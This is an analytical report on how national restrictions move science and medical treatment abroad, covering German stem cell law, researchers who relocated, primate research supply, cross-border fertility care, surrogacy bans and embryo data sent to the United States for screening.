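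### Criminal liability for working with foreign teams

Under the Stem Cell Act, anyone who imported or used hESCs without a licence faced a fine or up to three years in prison. The original text did not specify whether "use" meant only use in Germany. This mattered because German criminal law can apply to people who take part from Germany in acts abroad, even if those acts are lawful where they happen. A scientist in Munich who advised a team in Stockholm on a cell line derived in 2004 could not be sure this was legal.

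The DFG commissioned a legal opinion to settle the question. According to The Scientist, the experts came from a law firm in Bonn and the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg. Taupitz reports that they interpreted the Act as applying only within Germany, since the licensing system covered only imports into the country and use there. On that view, advising a foreign team was not a crime, because the team was not committing an offence under German law.

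The opinion still left several groups at risk of prosecution. Under the general rules on joint offences, a scientist who divided the experiments with a foreign partner could be liable for the whole project. University scientists and staff of some publicly funded institutes faced a further risk, because the criminal code has stricter rules for public officials who act abroad. The Scientist magazine summed up the advice as a warning to professors to be careful. Other lawyers read the Act more broadly, and it was unclear which reading the courts would adopt.

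| Activity involving newer lines abroad | Original Stem Cell Act | Since August 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a foreign team from Germany | Disputed; no offence according to the DFG's experts | No offence |
| Sharing the experiments with a foreign team | Serious risk, even on the narrow reading | No offence |
| Working in a foreign laboratory as a German professor | Risk as a public official | No offence |
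| Working abroad as the foreign partner of a German scientist | Offence in some cases, on the broadest reading | No offence |

The right-hand column reflects the 2008 amendment, which limited the Act to imports and to cells located in Germany. The amendment did not change the Embryo Protection Act, so a scientist in Germany who helps derive a new stem cell line abroad still commits a crime.

CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reported that before the amendment, Germans in EU projects avoided visiting partner laboratories that used newer lines because they feared prosecution on their return. Their partners worried that a German who took a leading role, such as heading a work package, might face legal action.

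A scientist who resigned and took a job in Britain was thus probably at less legal risk than one who kept a German chair and shared an experiment with a British colleague. Scientists in the United States faced no such threat, and most of their papers on deriving stem cell lines had foreign co-authors. German law deterred joint projects, which were the easiest way to continue restricted work abroad. Stafford's *Stem cell collaboration illegal* suggested that leaving the country might be the only legal option for anyone who wanted to produce new lines.

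### Import licences and departures

Few laboratories applied for licences at first. Stafford's *Stem cells trickle into Germany* (2003) counted seven applications and five approvals since the law took effect in July 2002. The federal government's latest report on the Act, Bundesregierung (2025), gives the later figures.

| Period | Licences issued | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 to December 2019 | 153 | 8.7 |
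| 2020–2021 | 22 | 11 |
| 2022–2023 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 191 | 8.9 |

Research has evidently continued under the law. At the end of 2023, 134 of the licences were still valid, and about 100 research groups at 52 institutions held at least one. Six of the 16 licences from the last two years went to people or institutions that had never had one.

The figures cannot show how much work went abroad or how much the law prevented, because scientists who gave up the idea never applied. Stafford reported that some observers took the slow start as a sign that leading German scientists were moving their work to other countries. The delay could equally have meant that laboratories needed time to learn a new technique or preferred to study other cells.

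There is better evidence that scientists left the field than that they left Germany. In 2006 the DFG stated that it knew of researchers who had deliberately avoided hESC work or withdrawn from it. They saw poor prospects in it, and people in Germany often disparaged the research. Taupitz repeats this in a long account of the damage the Act had done, but names nobody who emigrated. He favoured looser rules, so he had good reason to cite emigrants if he knew of any. The omission is only weak evidence that few emigrated, though, because he could easily have missed young scientists who trained abroad and stayed there.

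The other data do not supply the missing evidence. Germany's low output of hESC papers fits either explanation, for the reasons given in the American case. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt's estimate of Germany's losses to countries with looser rules covers gene research after 2012, when most of the legal risk of collaborating on hESCs had already gone.

### The charge of double standards

Critics accused the Bundestag of leaving foreign scientists to do what it had made a crime at home and then letting Germans use the results. Some compared this to receiving stolen goods. The charge resembles one of regulatory arbitrage, except that a whole country, rather than one laboratory, benefits from looser rules abroad.

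Taupitz rejects the comparison with stolen goods. The law punishes buyers of stolen goods because they help keep thieves in business and because every country condemns theft. But many countries permit the derivation of hESC lines, and he doubts that German purchases lead to more of it. Whether they do depends on how well the cut-off date works, so critics had a stronger argument on this point after the Bundestag moved the date.

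Another reply is that a state's laws normally apply only within its borders, so parliament can reject the derivation of embryonic stem cells without claiming authority over British laboratories. This explains why Germany doesn't try to punish British scientists, but it doesn't explain why Germans may use the cells those scientists derive.

Defenders of the Act also point out that the embryos had no prospect of being born. German law allows clinics to discard embryos that they cannot transfer to a woman, and Taupitz doubts that deriving cells from them first adds a serious wrong. The Act itself (*Stammzellgesetz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2002) prevents officials from refusing a licence merely because the cells came from human embryos. But this argument for allowing imports weakens the case for the Embryo Protection Act, because if deriving cells from a surplus embryo is no serious wrong in Britain,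 it is hard to see why it should be a crime in Germany.

Critics also object to the cutoff date. If destroying an embryo is wrong, they argue, it was as wrong in December 2001 as in January 2002, and they see no principle that could separate the two. Takala and Häyry reply on the legislators' behalf that the difference lies in the consequences of using the cells, since using an old line need not encourage anyone to destroy another embryo, whereas a market for new lines might.

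They note that many people also object to benefiting from a wrong even when doing so does not encourage further wrongdoing, as with using data from Nazi medical experiments. They suggest that this explains why Germany would refuse lines made illegally in Germany but accept lines from countries without that past. They find the position defensible if one accepts all its premises, but fragile otherwise.

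Taupitz adds that fertility treatment in Germany has always relied on knowledge from destructive embryo research in other countries. Germans had therefore accepted this kind of benefit long before the Stem Cell Act. A critic could answer that this only shows the double standard existed before the Act.

### Requests for change in 2026

Takala and Häyry foresaw that the same problem would return with medical treatments. The Act allows imports for research only, and foreign companies may develop treatments from lines derived after Germany's cut-off date. If the Bundestag announced in advance that it would admit such treatments, it would encourage people to derive more lines. To remain consistent, it would have to say nothing until the benefits became too great to ignore, and then admit the existing treatments with a new cut-off date.

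German science organisations now say the rules cause serious disadvantages and delays in fields including cell-based therapies. In *Innovationsfreiheitsgesetz*, a letter of 20 May to the research minister, Dorothee Bär, the Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen (2026) asked the government to review and modernise the rules as part of a planned law on freedom to innovate. The alliance, which includes the DFG and the Max Planck Society, wrote that Germany restricts hESC research more than almost any other European country. In July the DFG entered the same request in the Bundestag's lobby register (Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, *Modernisierung der Regelungen für embryonale Stammzellforschung*, 2026).

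The Bundestag last amended the Act in 2017, changing only the rules on written forms. The cut-off date is still 1 May 2007, so the newest lines that German scientists may use are more than 19 years old. The alliance did not propose moving or abolishing the date. Moving it a second time would give laboratories newer cells but confirm to suppliers that German cut-off dates are temporary. The test the National Ethics Council proposed in 2007 would avoid this because it would depend on who prompted a derivation instead of when it took place.

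## Laboratories that moved: animal–human embryos and monkey research

Taupitz named no scientist who had left Germany because of the Stem Cell Act, but there are well-known cases in research on monkeys and on embryos that mix human and animal cells. Hiromitsu Nakauchi took his work on growing human organs in animals from Tokyo to California. Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, of the Salk Institute in San Diego, worked with a team in China to make embryos from human and monkey cells. Nikos Logothetis moved his brain research from Tübingen to Shanghai. Japan had banned the experiments Nakauchi wanted to do, the United States had only refused to fund Izpisua Belmonte's, and Logothetis's monkey research was legal in Germany throughout.

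### Nakauchi and Japan's limits on mixed embryos

Nakauchi wants to grow organs for transplant patients inside pigs or sheep. Researchers take an animal embryo that lacks a gene it needs to form an organ such as the pancreas, then inject stem cells from another species, which can form the missing organ as the embryo develops. The result is a chimera, an organism with cells from two sources. By 2010 Nakauchi had produced mice with working pancreases made of rat cells. In 2013 he grew a pancreas from another pig's cells in a pig that could not form its own, and the next step was to try human cells in large animals.

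Japan did not allow that step. *Ethical acceptability of research on human-animal chimeric embryos* (Mizuno, Akutsu and Kato, 2015) describes the guidelines the government issued in 2001 under a law on cloning. Scientists could put human cells into animal embryos only for basic research on transplantable organs. They had to stop within 14 days and could not transfer the embryo to a uterus. Organs form later, so Nakauchi could test in a dish whether human cells survived in an animal embryo, but not whether they would build an organ.

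Hiromitsu Nakauchi moved to Stanford University in early 2014 because of the Japanese ban, according to Stanford Medicine's *Growing human organs*. A government expert panel had already advised relaxing the rules in 2013, so his departure cannot have prompted that advice. He feared that the revision would take another year or more, and it took until 2019.

Nakauchi also received $6 million from the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, which Proposition 71 created, under a scheme for recruiting stem cell researchers from outside the state. He had trained at Stanford. Britain could have given him permission too. According to Mizuno and colleagues, British rules allowed researchers to transfer such embryos and grow them until halfway through gestation, subject to review of each project. The Japanese ban explains why he looked abroad, but he probably chose Stanford because of the grant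 and his old connections there.

Some of his laboratory's work stayed in Japan. The University of Tokyo's *Straight from the pages of science fiction!* (April 2016) still described him as a professor there, and by 2019 he was leading teams in both places. His group had continued the permitted dish experiments under the Japanese guidelines. The large-animal work with human cells is therefore a clear case of displacement, and a rare one in which the work that moved can be distinguished from the work that stayed.

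Then, in September 2015, the NIH stopped funding studies that put human pluripotent stem cells, which can become almost any tissue, into early animal embryos. Nakauchi had not yet won an NIH grant. The research remained legal, and he continued it with his California funding, but sheep and pigs are expensive and breed only in certain seasons. He also began testing cells that had already partly specialised, which the NIH rule did not cover. Riles would call this categorical arbitrage, and it took place in the United States, where Nakauchi had moved for its looser rules.

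### After Japan relaxed its rules

On 1 March 2019 Japan began allowing researchers to transfer these embryos to an animal's uterus and bring them to term. *The new Japanese regulation on human/non-human chimeras* reports that the change also permitted chimeras with human brain cells. By July an expert committee had approved Nakauchi's first project, according to Scientific American's *Japan Approves First Human-Animal Embryo Experiments*. He planned to grow mouse and rat embryos containing human cells almost to term, and later to ask for permission to grow pig embryos for up to 70 days. He had kept a laboratory in Tokyo, so he did not need to move one back to Japan.

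Progress since then has been slow, mainly for biological reasons. In 2018 Nakauchi and his colleagues had reported growing sheep embryos with human cells for 28 days, twice the old Japanese limit. The embryos contained very few human cells and nothing that resembled an organ. According to a report on a related project from AMED, the Japanese agency that funds medical research, one cause is that ordinary human stem cells die in mouse embryos because they are at a later stage of development than the embryos.

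In August 2025 the science ministry cleared another Japanese project, which will put human cells into pig embryos. CiRA Foundation's *Commencement of Research on Creation of Specified Embryos (Animal Aggregation Embryos)* (2025) reports that the foundation notified the ministry on 4 July and that the ministry cut short the usual 60-day wait on 8 August. The foundation is following a method published in 2023 by a Chinese group, which grew pig embryos for 28 days and found early kidney structures in which 50–65% of the cells were human. The Japanese project does not yet include transferring embryos to a uterus, although the law has allowed this since 2019. In August 2026 the Institute of Science Tokyo's *Blocking xenophagocytosis* (2026) reported a way to stop a mouse embryo's immune cells from eating rat cells, which improved the growth of rat pancreases in mice.

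Japan's ban lasted five years after Nakauchi left, but it may have set the country's research back less than his move suggests. His American experiments mostly showed that the next step was harder than he had hoped, and the most advanced result came from China rather than Japan or the United States.

### One experiment in Kunming

Izpisua Belmonte kept his laboratory in California and did one line of experiments abroad. The 2009 NIH guidelines had already barred federal money for putting human pluripotent stem cells into early primate embryos. But *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* notes that no federal law restricted creating part-human chimeras, so an American team with private money could have tried the experiments in the United States.

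The Spanish newspaper El País revealed the project on 31 July 2019. Lanese, in *First Human–Monkey Chimeras Developed in China*, quotes the newspaper's explanation that the team worked in China "to avoid legal issues". That phrase makes a funding rule sound like a prohibition. Lanese adds that China had no such restriction.

When the results appeared in April 2021, the Salk Institute gave a technical reason for the collaboration. Weizhi Ji's team at Kunming University of Science and Technology had developed a way to keep monkey embryos alive and growing outside the body for longer than before. The scientists injected human stem cells into macaque embryos and ended every experiment within 19 days of the injection. The human cells survived and mixed with the monkey cells better than in earlier experiments with pigs. Izpisua Belmonte's laboratory then studied how the two species' cells had communicated.

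It is unclear how much of this the American rule caused. Even with NIH funding, Izpisua Belmonte would have needed monkey embryos and Ji's method, and both were in Kunming. If the method had been available in San Diego, he would have needed a private donor, as Harvard's stem cell scientists did under Bush. The funding rule and the Chinese team's skills were both reasons to work in Kunming, and the published accounts do not show which mattered more to him. The arrangement resembles American scientists' work with foreign partners to derive stem cell lines.

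A joint experiment is also much quicker to set up than a new laboratory. Ji's centre opened in 2011 and housed about 1,500 monkeys by 2016, so the visitors had little to build.

### Logothetis leaves Tübingen

Logothetis studied perception at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, partly by recording from electrodes in the brains of macaques. In 2014 an animal rights group, SOKO Tierschutz, placed a caretaker in his laboratory who secretly filmed about 100 hours of work. After German television showed some of the footage, about 800 people protested outside the laboratory, and Logothetis and his family received death threats, according to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging*.

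In spring 2015 Logothetis announced that he would finish the monkey experiments already approved and then work only with rodents. The Max Planck Society (2015), which runs his institute, said it regretted the decision. No authority had told him to stop. Logothetis (2018) wrote to colleagues that the regional authority had never suggested it might withdraw his permits.

Logothetis and the Max Planck Society disagree about why he gave up. In its open letter of August 2018, the society said that the decision was his alone, that it had advised him against it, and that it had paid his legal and security costs. Logothetis replied that he had spent nine months asking its leaders to defend the research in public and that they had not answered most of his letters. He also accused them of refusing to support other group leaders who wanted to continue monkey work with their own funds. Each side was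 defending its reputation, but neither blamed German law.

In February 2018, almost three years after Logothetis had renounced monkey research, the Max Planck Society (2018) announced that a court had issued penalty orders, which in Germany impose a punishment without a full trial, against him and two others at the institute. The case concerned whether the laboratory should have put down three sick animals sooner. The society suspended his responsibility for animal experiments while he appealed. In December the court agreed to drop the case in return for a payment, and the Max Planck Society's *Statement of the MPG on the discontinuation of proceedings against Nikos Logothetis* (2019) confirmed that he would get his full functions back.

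He announced his move to China a year later, when he faced no ban, charge or suspension. He may still have feared another campaign or prosecution.

Logothetis became co-director of the International Center for Primate Brain Research in Shanghai with Mu-ming Poo, a leading Chinese neuroscientist. Speaking of Research (2020), a group that defends animal experiments, quotes him as citing excellent gene-editing groups and much greater acceptance of primate research by the authorities and the public among the attractions. The new building was to house as many as 6,000 monkeys. The city of Shanghai and the Chinese Academy of Sciences fund the centre, and he moved most of his team there over about two years, according to a news report from the journal Science reproduced in the University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)* (2022).

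This was the most complete of the three relocations, but it was not displacement by the definition used here, because Germany had not restricted the work. His monkey research would have been listed as abandoned in a 2017 count and as located in Shanghai in a 2022 count.

The animal rights group PETA accused him of "ethics dumping", the European Commission's term for taking research that would be ethically unacceptable in Europe to poorer countries with weaker safeguards. The accusation fits badly, since German authorities had licensed his monkey experiments. PETA also asked the Journal of Neurophysiology to reject any research his group did in China. The editor replied that authors anywhere could submit if they met the journal's ethical standards. If leading journals did refuse such papers, their refusal could substitute for extraterritorial law, because a scientist would gain much less prestige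 by moving.

### Permission or resources

Japan's ban is the only one of these rules that clearly caused a departure. Money, animals or skilled colleagues influenced the destination in all three cases. Other scientists who went to China to study monkeys in those years gave similar reasons. Li Xiao-Jiang, a geneticist at Emory University in Atlanta, said in 2016 that a research monkey cost $6,000 to buy and $20 a day to keep in the United States, compared with $1,000 and $5 in China. Anna Wang Roe, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, complained of American paperwork, which she estimated took a quarter of her team's time. But Zhejiang University also gave her a new institute with a five-year budget of $25 million.

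Paperwork falls between permission and resources. It makes each experiment slower and more expensive, so a strict country can lose scientists without banning anything.

National figures show a shift towards China but not how much of it consists of research that moved. Zimmer, in *As Primate Research Drops in Europe, Overseas Options Appeal*, reports that the European Union used nearly 10,000 monkeys in 2008 and about 6,000 in 2011. Over the following decade the work grew in China and Japan. The Economist attributed most of that growth to new and expanded domestic programmes, so Chinese scientists would probably have done much of it whatever Europe decided. China's national brain project, which relies heavily on monkeys, had a first budget of $746 million. The Science report gave these numbers in 2022:

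| Facility | Monkeys |
|---|---|
| Kunming Institute of Zoology, new building | Space for 5,000 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes in Shanghai | More than 1,000, possibly doubling or tripling |
| Breeding and research centre in Hainan | Possibly 20,000 within a decade |
| All seven US national primate research centres | 18,000–20,000 |

Animals also tie research to a place, whereas cell lines can be imported. Poo wanted to share his gene-edited monkeys, but the major airlines no longer carry primates as cargo, so foreign scientists have to go to Shanghai to work with them.

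China tightened that tie in 2020, when it stopped exporting research monkeys at the start of the pandemic. ChinaTalk's *The Monkey Supply Chain* puts China's share of American laboratory monkey imports at 62.8% in 2018, 48.5% in 2019 and zero since. American prices rose from a few thousand dollars to $20,000 or more. In a later survey, 64% of NIH-supported researchers reported trouble obtaining primates. American researchers who wanted Chinese monkeys now had a reason to go to China that was unrelated to American rules.

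This attraction has weakened since 2025. The Straits Times' *$33,800 lab monkeys show China’s quest to rival US biotech* reports that a Chinese state laboratory paid 178,000 yuan, about US$26,000, for each of 40 monkeys in June 2026, nearly twice the price a year earlier. Some monkeys in the United States sold for more than $50,000 in 2024, so China is still cheaper, but not by the sixfold margin that Li described. Chinese drug companies need the animals for safety tests, and a shortage can add four to ten months to planning a study. Semafor's *China’s biotech boom drives up lab monkey prices* (2026) traces the shortage partly to breeders who did not expand their colonies in 2023 because investment had fallen. A foreign neuroscientist would now compete with these companies for animals.

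The United States has begun to withdraw from monkey research. The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention closed its primate programme and that the NIH approached one of its national centres about becoming an animal sanctuary. Templeton (2026), in *OHSU board contemplates closure of primate research center*, describes the first public discussion of closing or shrinking the Oregon centre, the largest of the seven. The pressure is mainly financial, as it was under Bush. Private donors may find it harder to fill the gap this time, because a monkey colony costs far more to keep than cell cultures.

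These changes are too recent to show up in author addresses. If American scientists look to China, they will find joint projects, the easiest route, partly blocked. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* reported in October 2025 that the NIH had made it harder to work with foreign laboratories, and that the Chinese-led mapping project already largely excluded the United States.

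## Patients who travel for restricted fertility treatment

Few scientists have moved a laboratory to escape a rule, but tens of thousands of Europeans a year have fertility treatment outside the country where they live, which researchers call cross-border reproductive care. This is only indirect evidence about research, because patients can move far more easily than laboratories. A patient needs a few appointments, pays the clinic herself and is soon home again, whereas a scientist has to set up a laboratory. A rule that leads many patients to travel might therefore still move hardly any scientists, and if few patients travel, even fewer scientists would probably move.

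Most governments do not know how many patients leave or arrive. *Migrating to reproduce* (European Data Journalism Network, 2018) reports that only Slovenia and Bulgaria shared figures when journalists asked the health authorities of the 28 EU member states where patients came from. ESHRE, the European society of specialists in reproductive medicine, is still developing the first EU-wide register of treatment cycles. A cycle is one round of treatment, such as collecting and fertilising eggs, or thawing an embryo and transferring it to the uterus.

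### One month in 46 clinics

The most widely cited figures come from a survey for ESHRE by Shenfield, de Mouzon and colleagues (2010), *Cross border reproductive care in six European countries*. Clinics in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland asked their foreign patients to fill in an anonymous form during one calendar month. The 46 clinics that took part collected 1,230 forms. Patients came from 49 countries, but 31.8% came from Italy, 14.4% from Germany, 12.1% from the Netherlands and 8.7% from France.

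The form asked why they had travelled. Legal reasons dominated among patients from five countries.

| Patients' country | Share citing legal reasons |
|---|---|
| Germany | 80.2% |
| Norway | 71.6% |
| Italy | 70.6% |
| France | 64.5% |
| Sweden | 56.6% |

These shares match the laws of the time. Germany's Embryo Protection Act, which stops its scientists from deriving stem cell lines, also prohibits egg donation, and most German women in the survey went to the Czech Republic, where egg donation is legal. France treated only heterosexual couples, and most French patients went to Belgium. British patients had fewer legal obstacles and were more likely than others to say that treatment was easier to get abroad; 34% of them gave this reason.

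Hertz, Nelson and Suñol's *Attitudes toward Regulations of Reproductive Care in the European Union*, a later survey of one Spanish clinic's former patients, found the same contrast. Among the Germans, 91% had wanted eggs, sperm or embryos that their own country did not allow. Only 3% of the English patients gave that reason, while 69% had wanted faster treatment. However, the German group had only 23 people, and the clinic invited only patients who had had a child.

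Shenfield and colleagues estimated that foreigners had 24,000–30,000 cycles a year in the six countries. The published figures imply the following steps:

1. If every month were like the one surveyed, 1,230 forms would mean 14,760 cycles a year.
2. Other clinics in the six countries also treated foreigners. A total of 24,000–30,000 implies that the 46 clinics provided between about half and three fifths of these cycles.
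3. Many patients need more than one cycle. At about 2.2 cycles each, the total comes to 11,000–14,000 patients.

The second step is the weakest, because nobody had a list of all the clinics' foreign patients. The clinics also volunteered to take part, and a single month may not be typical. The estimate leaves out every other destination, although people often quote it as a total for Europe.

*Cross-border reproductive care in Belgium*, by Pennings, Autin and colleagues, counted 2,117 foreign patients in 2007 at 16 of the 18 Belgian centres licensed to create embryos. This gives some support to Shenfield's survey, in which Belgian clinics returned 29.7% of the forms, about 365. Scaled to a year at 2.2 cycles per patient, those forms represent roughly 2,000 patients.

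The Czech figures agree less well. Czech clinics returned 20.5% of the survey forms, and scaling these up in the same way gives about 5,000–6,000 cycles a year. Volejníková, Šťastná and Kocourková (2025), in *Cross-border Reproductive Care in Czechia*, used a national register to which every clinic must report. They counted a cycle as cross-border only if the woman lived abroad, was not a Czech citizen and did not have Czech public insurance for it. Even by this strict definition, about 66,000 of the 176,588 cycles that began between 2016 and 2019 were cross-border, or roughly 16,500 a year. Either travel to Czech clinics about tripled in a decade or the survey missed much of it.

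Legal reasons probably explain much, but not all, of this travel. About 32% of the foreigners' cycles used donated eggs, compared with 3% for Czech patients. Slovaks were the third-largest group of foreigners, and the two countries' shared history and similar languages make Czech clinics an easy choice for them. A standard cycle cost €2,400–3,000, which would attract some patients from countries with no relevant ban.

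All of these studies count only people who travelled, and not all of them, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the people affected by a restriction go abroad.

### Italy's 2004 law

Italy allows a before-and-after comparison because it went from almost no rules on assisted reproduction to some of Europe's strictest. Italy Magazine's *What Makes the Expanded Italian Surrogacy Ban Unique?* notes that the country did not regulate the field before 2004. Law 40 of that year limited treatment to heterosexual couples and banned donated eggs, donated sperm and surrogacy. Doctors could create no more than three embryos per cycle and had to transfer them all at once, which lowered older women's chances of pregnancy and raised younger women's risk of triplets.

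Pennings and colleagues cite a count from a group of foreign clinics, which treated 1,315 Italians before the law and 3,610 a year after it. Opponents of the law collected these figures for their campaign and chose which clinics to ask, so the totals are not reliable. But the increase is much larger than the general growth in fertility travel. The number of foreign patients in Belgium rose by 45% between 2003 and 2007, or about 10% a year, and part of that rise came from one centre that supplied figures only from 2005. At that rate, the clinics would have treated about 1,450 Italians without the law. The other 2,160 or so are a rough estimate of the law's effect there.

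Law 40 itself set up Italy's national register of fertility treatments, so the register has no data from before the law, and the number of treatments the law stopped is unknown. A displacement rate therefore cannot be calculated from the number of extra travellers.

The Constitutional Court then undid much of the law, a piece at a time.

| Year | What the court changed |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Struck down the three-embryo limit and the duty to transfer all embryos at once |
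| 2014 | Struck down the ban on donated eggs and sperm for infertile couples |
| 2015 | Allowed embryo testing for couples who carry serious genetic diseases |
| 2025 | Allowed both women in a couple to register as parents of a child conceived abroad |

Italians kept going abroad for donated eggs after Italy's ban ended in 2014, so the law was not their only reason to travel. Italy was still the second-largest source of foreign patients in Czech clinics between 2016 and 2019, with 6,890 cycles. It is unclear whether the total number of Italians travelling fell, because those in Shenfield's survey had gone mostly to Spain and Switzerland, and neither country has published a comparable series.

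Cross-border treatment continued partly because the court left other parts of the law in place. The European Data Journalism Network describes two Italian women who chose a Barcelona clinic in 2015 because Italy does not treat same-sex couples. Legalisation also did not create a supply of eggs. Italian law does not allow payment to donors and few women came forward, so clinics bought frozen eggs from foreign banks, which spared these patients the journey.

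The 2025 ruling made travel easier for female couples. Their children had previously had only one legal mother in Italy, according to Welforum. On the same day, the court upheld the exclusion of single women from treatment, and both single women and female couples still have to go abroad.

### Surrogacy in Asia

Commercial surrogacy means paying a woman to carry a child for someone else. Most of the rich countries whose citizens pay for it abroad restrict it at home. In the 2010s, several Asian countries that had allowed it barred foreigners from using it.

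| Country | When it closed to foreigners |
|---|---|
| India | Gay couples and single people from late 2012, nearly everyone else in November 2015 |
| Thailand | July 2015, after a crackdown on clinics in 2014 |
| Nepal | 2015 |
| Cambodia | Late 2016 |

As each country restricted surrogacy for foreigners, agencies moved to another. When India's visa rules shut out gay couples, agencies sent many of them to Thailand and Nepal. Nepal did not let its own women act as surrogates for foreigners, so Indian women travelled to Kathmandu to give birth. Thailand imposed its restrictions after reports that an Australian couple had left a baby with Down's syndrome with his Thai surrogate. Agencies then opened in Cambodia, including one run by Tammy Davis-Charles, an Australian nurse who had worked in surrogacy in Thailand. Cambodian police arrested her in November 2016, weeks after the health ministry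 banned surrogacy, and a court later sentenced her to 18 months in prison. By then some agencies were offering embryo transfers in Laos.

Surrogacy agencies moved, and they could do so within months because their main assets (client lists, contracts with doctors and frozen embryos) could all be moved with them. The surrogates could travel too, and they carried much of the legal risk. In 2018 Cambodian police charged more than 30 pregnant women with human trafficking and released them on condition that they raise the children themselves.

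Nobody counted the couples who followed the agencies, went somewhere more expensive or gave up. As with carbon leakage, displacement may have fallen as more countries closed, since an American surrogacy costs several times what an Indian one did. *Tra madre surrogata e bambino un legame profondo* (2026), in the Italian Catholic newspaper Avvenire, puts current demand at about 250 Italian and 500 British couples a year. It gives no source for these figures, and it names India as a main place of birth, though India closed surrogacy to foreigners more than ten years earlier.

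Avvenire's *Maternità surrogata, «sempre un disvalore»* (2026) reports that Italian and Polish lawyers who support surrogacy bans agreed at a meeting that national bans need coordination between states to work. Italy's family minister, Eugenia Roccella, called there for a coalition of willing countries.

### Laws that punish treatment abroad

A country can also try to stop its citizens from going abroad for treatment. Turkey became the first to do this for fertility treatment in March 2010, when its health ministry extended a long-standing ban on donated eggs and sperm to treatment abroad. The sociologist Zeynep Gürtin examined the rule in *Banning reproductive travel* (2011). Turkish clinics that refer patients abroad can lose their licence, and officials cited a criminal law against concealing a child's parentage, which carries a prison sentence.

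The Turkish government can rarely discover what happened in a foreign clinic, but it can inspect Turkish ones, and the threat of inspection may be more effective. In Pennings and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 16 Belgian centres worked with a doctor in the patient's own country, who could handle scans and prescriptions before the trip. Without such a doctor, a patient has to make more journeys and find a clinic without help. Even so, Turkish patients continued to use clinics in Northern Cyprus, a short flight away. There are no counts from before and after 2010 to show how many patients the rule discouraged.

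Law 169 of 4 November 2024 amended Italy's Law 40 so that Italian citizens face the same penalties for surrogacy abroad as at home. According to Università Cattolica's *Surrogacy as a universal crime*, these are three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. The amendment covers only surrogacy, so an Italian who buys donated eggs in Prague commits no crime.

The first evidence of the law's effect comes from its opponents. Open's *La figlia di Chiara Tagliaferri e Nicola Lagioia* (2026) quotes Filomena Gallo, a lawyer who leads the Associazione Luca Coscioni, which campaigns for access to treatment. About 30 couples had contacted the group before the law took effect. Prosecutors closed almost all of the resulting investigations because the couples had acted before surrogacy abroad was a crime. Other couples planning to use a surrogate decided to go ahead anyway.

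This evidence doesn't show that the law has failed. The closed cases concerned the law's timing, so they don't show whether courts will enforce it. Couples who gave up had less reason to contact a lawyer who helps people go ahead. An arrangement that began when the law took effect in December 2024 would have produced a child only in late 2025 or 2026, so prosecutors have had few cases to pursue.

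In Australia, New South Wales, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory make it a crime for residents to pay for surrogacy overseas. Everingham and colleagues surveyed people who had used or were considering surrogacy, and reported in the Medical Journal of Australia in 2014 that these laws deterred only a small minority. The respondents belonged to surrogacy support networks, which people who abandon the idea are likely to leave, so the true share deterred is probably higher.

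Italian towns may deter more people from using surrogates abroad than prosecutors do. Gallo says that some towns still refuse to register the foreign birth certificates of children born to surrogates, so a child's legal status can depend on where the family lives. Parents who expect years of paperwork over passports and custody have a reason to stay at home even if they don't expect to be convicted.

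Switzerland bans surrogacy in its constitution but has decided not to follow Italy in making it a crime to use surrogacy abroad. According to Tio.ch's *Maternità surrogata in Svizzera*, the government reasoned that most of the evidence would be in another country and that convicting the parents could harm the child. The canton of Zurich registered 82 surrogacy cases between 2010 and 2023, and observers assume that many more go unrecorded.

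### Embryo data sent to the United States

Some British couples have used a restricted fertility service without travelling. American companies sell polygenic embryo screening, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict an embryo's height, intelligence or risk of common diseases. UK clinics are not allowed to offer it. The Guardian article *IVF couples in Britain use legal loophole to get IQ predictions* (Devlin, 2025) reported that some couples had obtained their embryos' raw genetic data under data protection law and sent it abroad to have the embryos ranked.

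UK clinics may legally test embryos for an abnormal number of chromosomes, and newer versions of that test often sequence the embryo's whole genome. Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* describes how patients ask the clinic for the sequence data, an American company scores it, and the patients then ask the clinic to transfer a particular embryo.

Julia Chain, chair of the UK's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, says polygenic screening is unlawful in the UK. British law allows embryo tests only for listed purposes, such as finding a serious genetic condition known to run in the family. Polygenic scores estimate the likelihood of a condition and don't establish whether an embryo has it. The regulator's chief executive, Peter Thompson, accepts that nothing stops a couple from seeking the analysis overseas, but he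 thinks a licensed clinic should not use the result to decide which embryo to transfer.

A clinic can follow that instruction only if it knows why a couple prefers one embryo, and couples don't have to say. Cristina Hickman, the founder of a London clinic, raised the problem with the regulator and the press. She doubts that a judge would support a clinic that insisted on embryo three when the patient had asked for embryo one.

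Nobody has published a count of the couples involved, so the practice may still be rare. But it is easier than any other way around national restrictions described so far, because the embryos, patients and doctors stay in Britain and only a data file and a payment go abroad. The regulator could try to limit the data that clinics produce or release, but patients have a legal right to much of it. Scientists who depend on monkeys or living cells cannot avoid restrictions by sending a file abroad.

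### Travel as a safety valve

The bioethicist Guido Pennings, who worked on both the Belgian and the six-country surveys, thinks states should tolerate this travel. In *Reproductive tourism as moral pluralism in motion* (2002), he argues that people in a democracy disagree sincerely about embryos, donors and families, and that a majority may write its view into law. The minority must then obey a rule it considers wrong in one of the most personal decisions of life. Pennings calls travel a safety valve because it reduces this conflict by letting members of the minority act on their own views abroad while the majority's law stays in place.

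Pennings argues that a country that keeps a strict law should at least let patients seek treatment abroad, but he does not regard such travel as the best outcome. According to Hertz and colleagues, an ESHRE task force on which he served recommended that countries loosen their rules so that fewer patients would have to travel.

Cost limits who can travel for treatment. Jacques de Mouzon, who worked on the Shenfield survey, told the European Data Journalism Network that a cycle costs €3,000–6,000 before travel and accommodation, more than the lower middle class can afford. Patients who cannot pay remain fully bound by the restrictions the majority has chosen.

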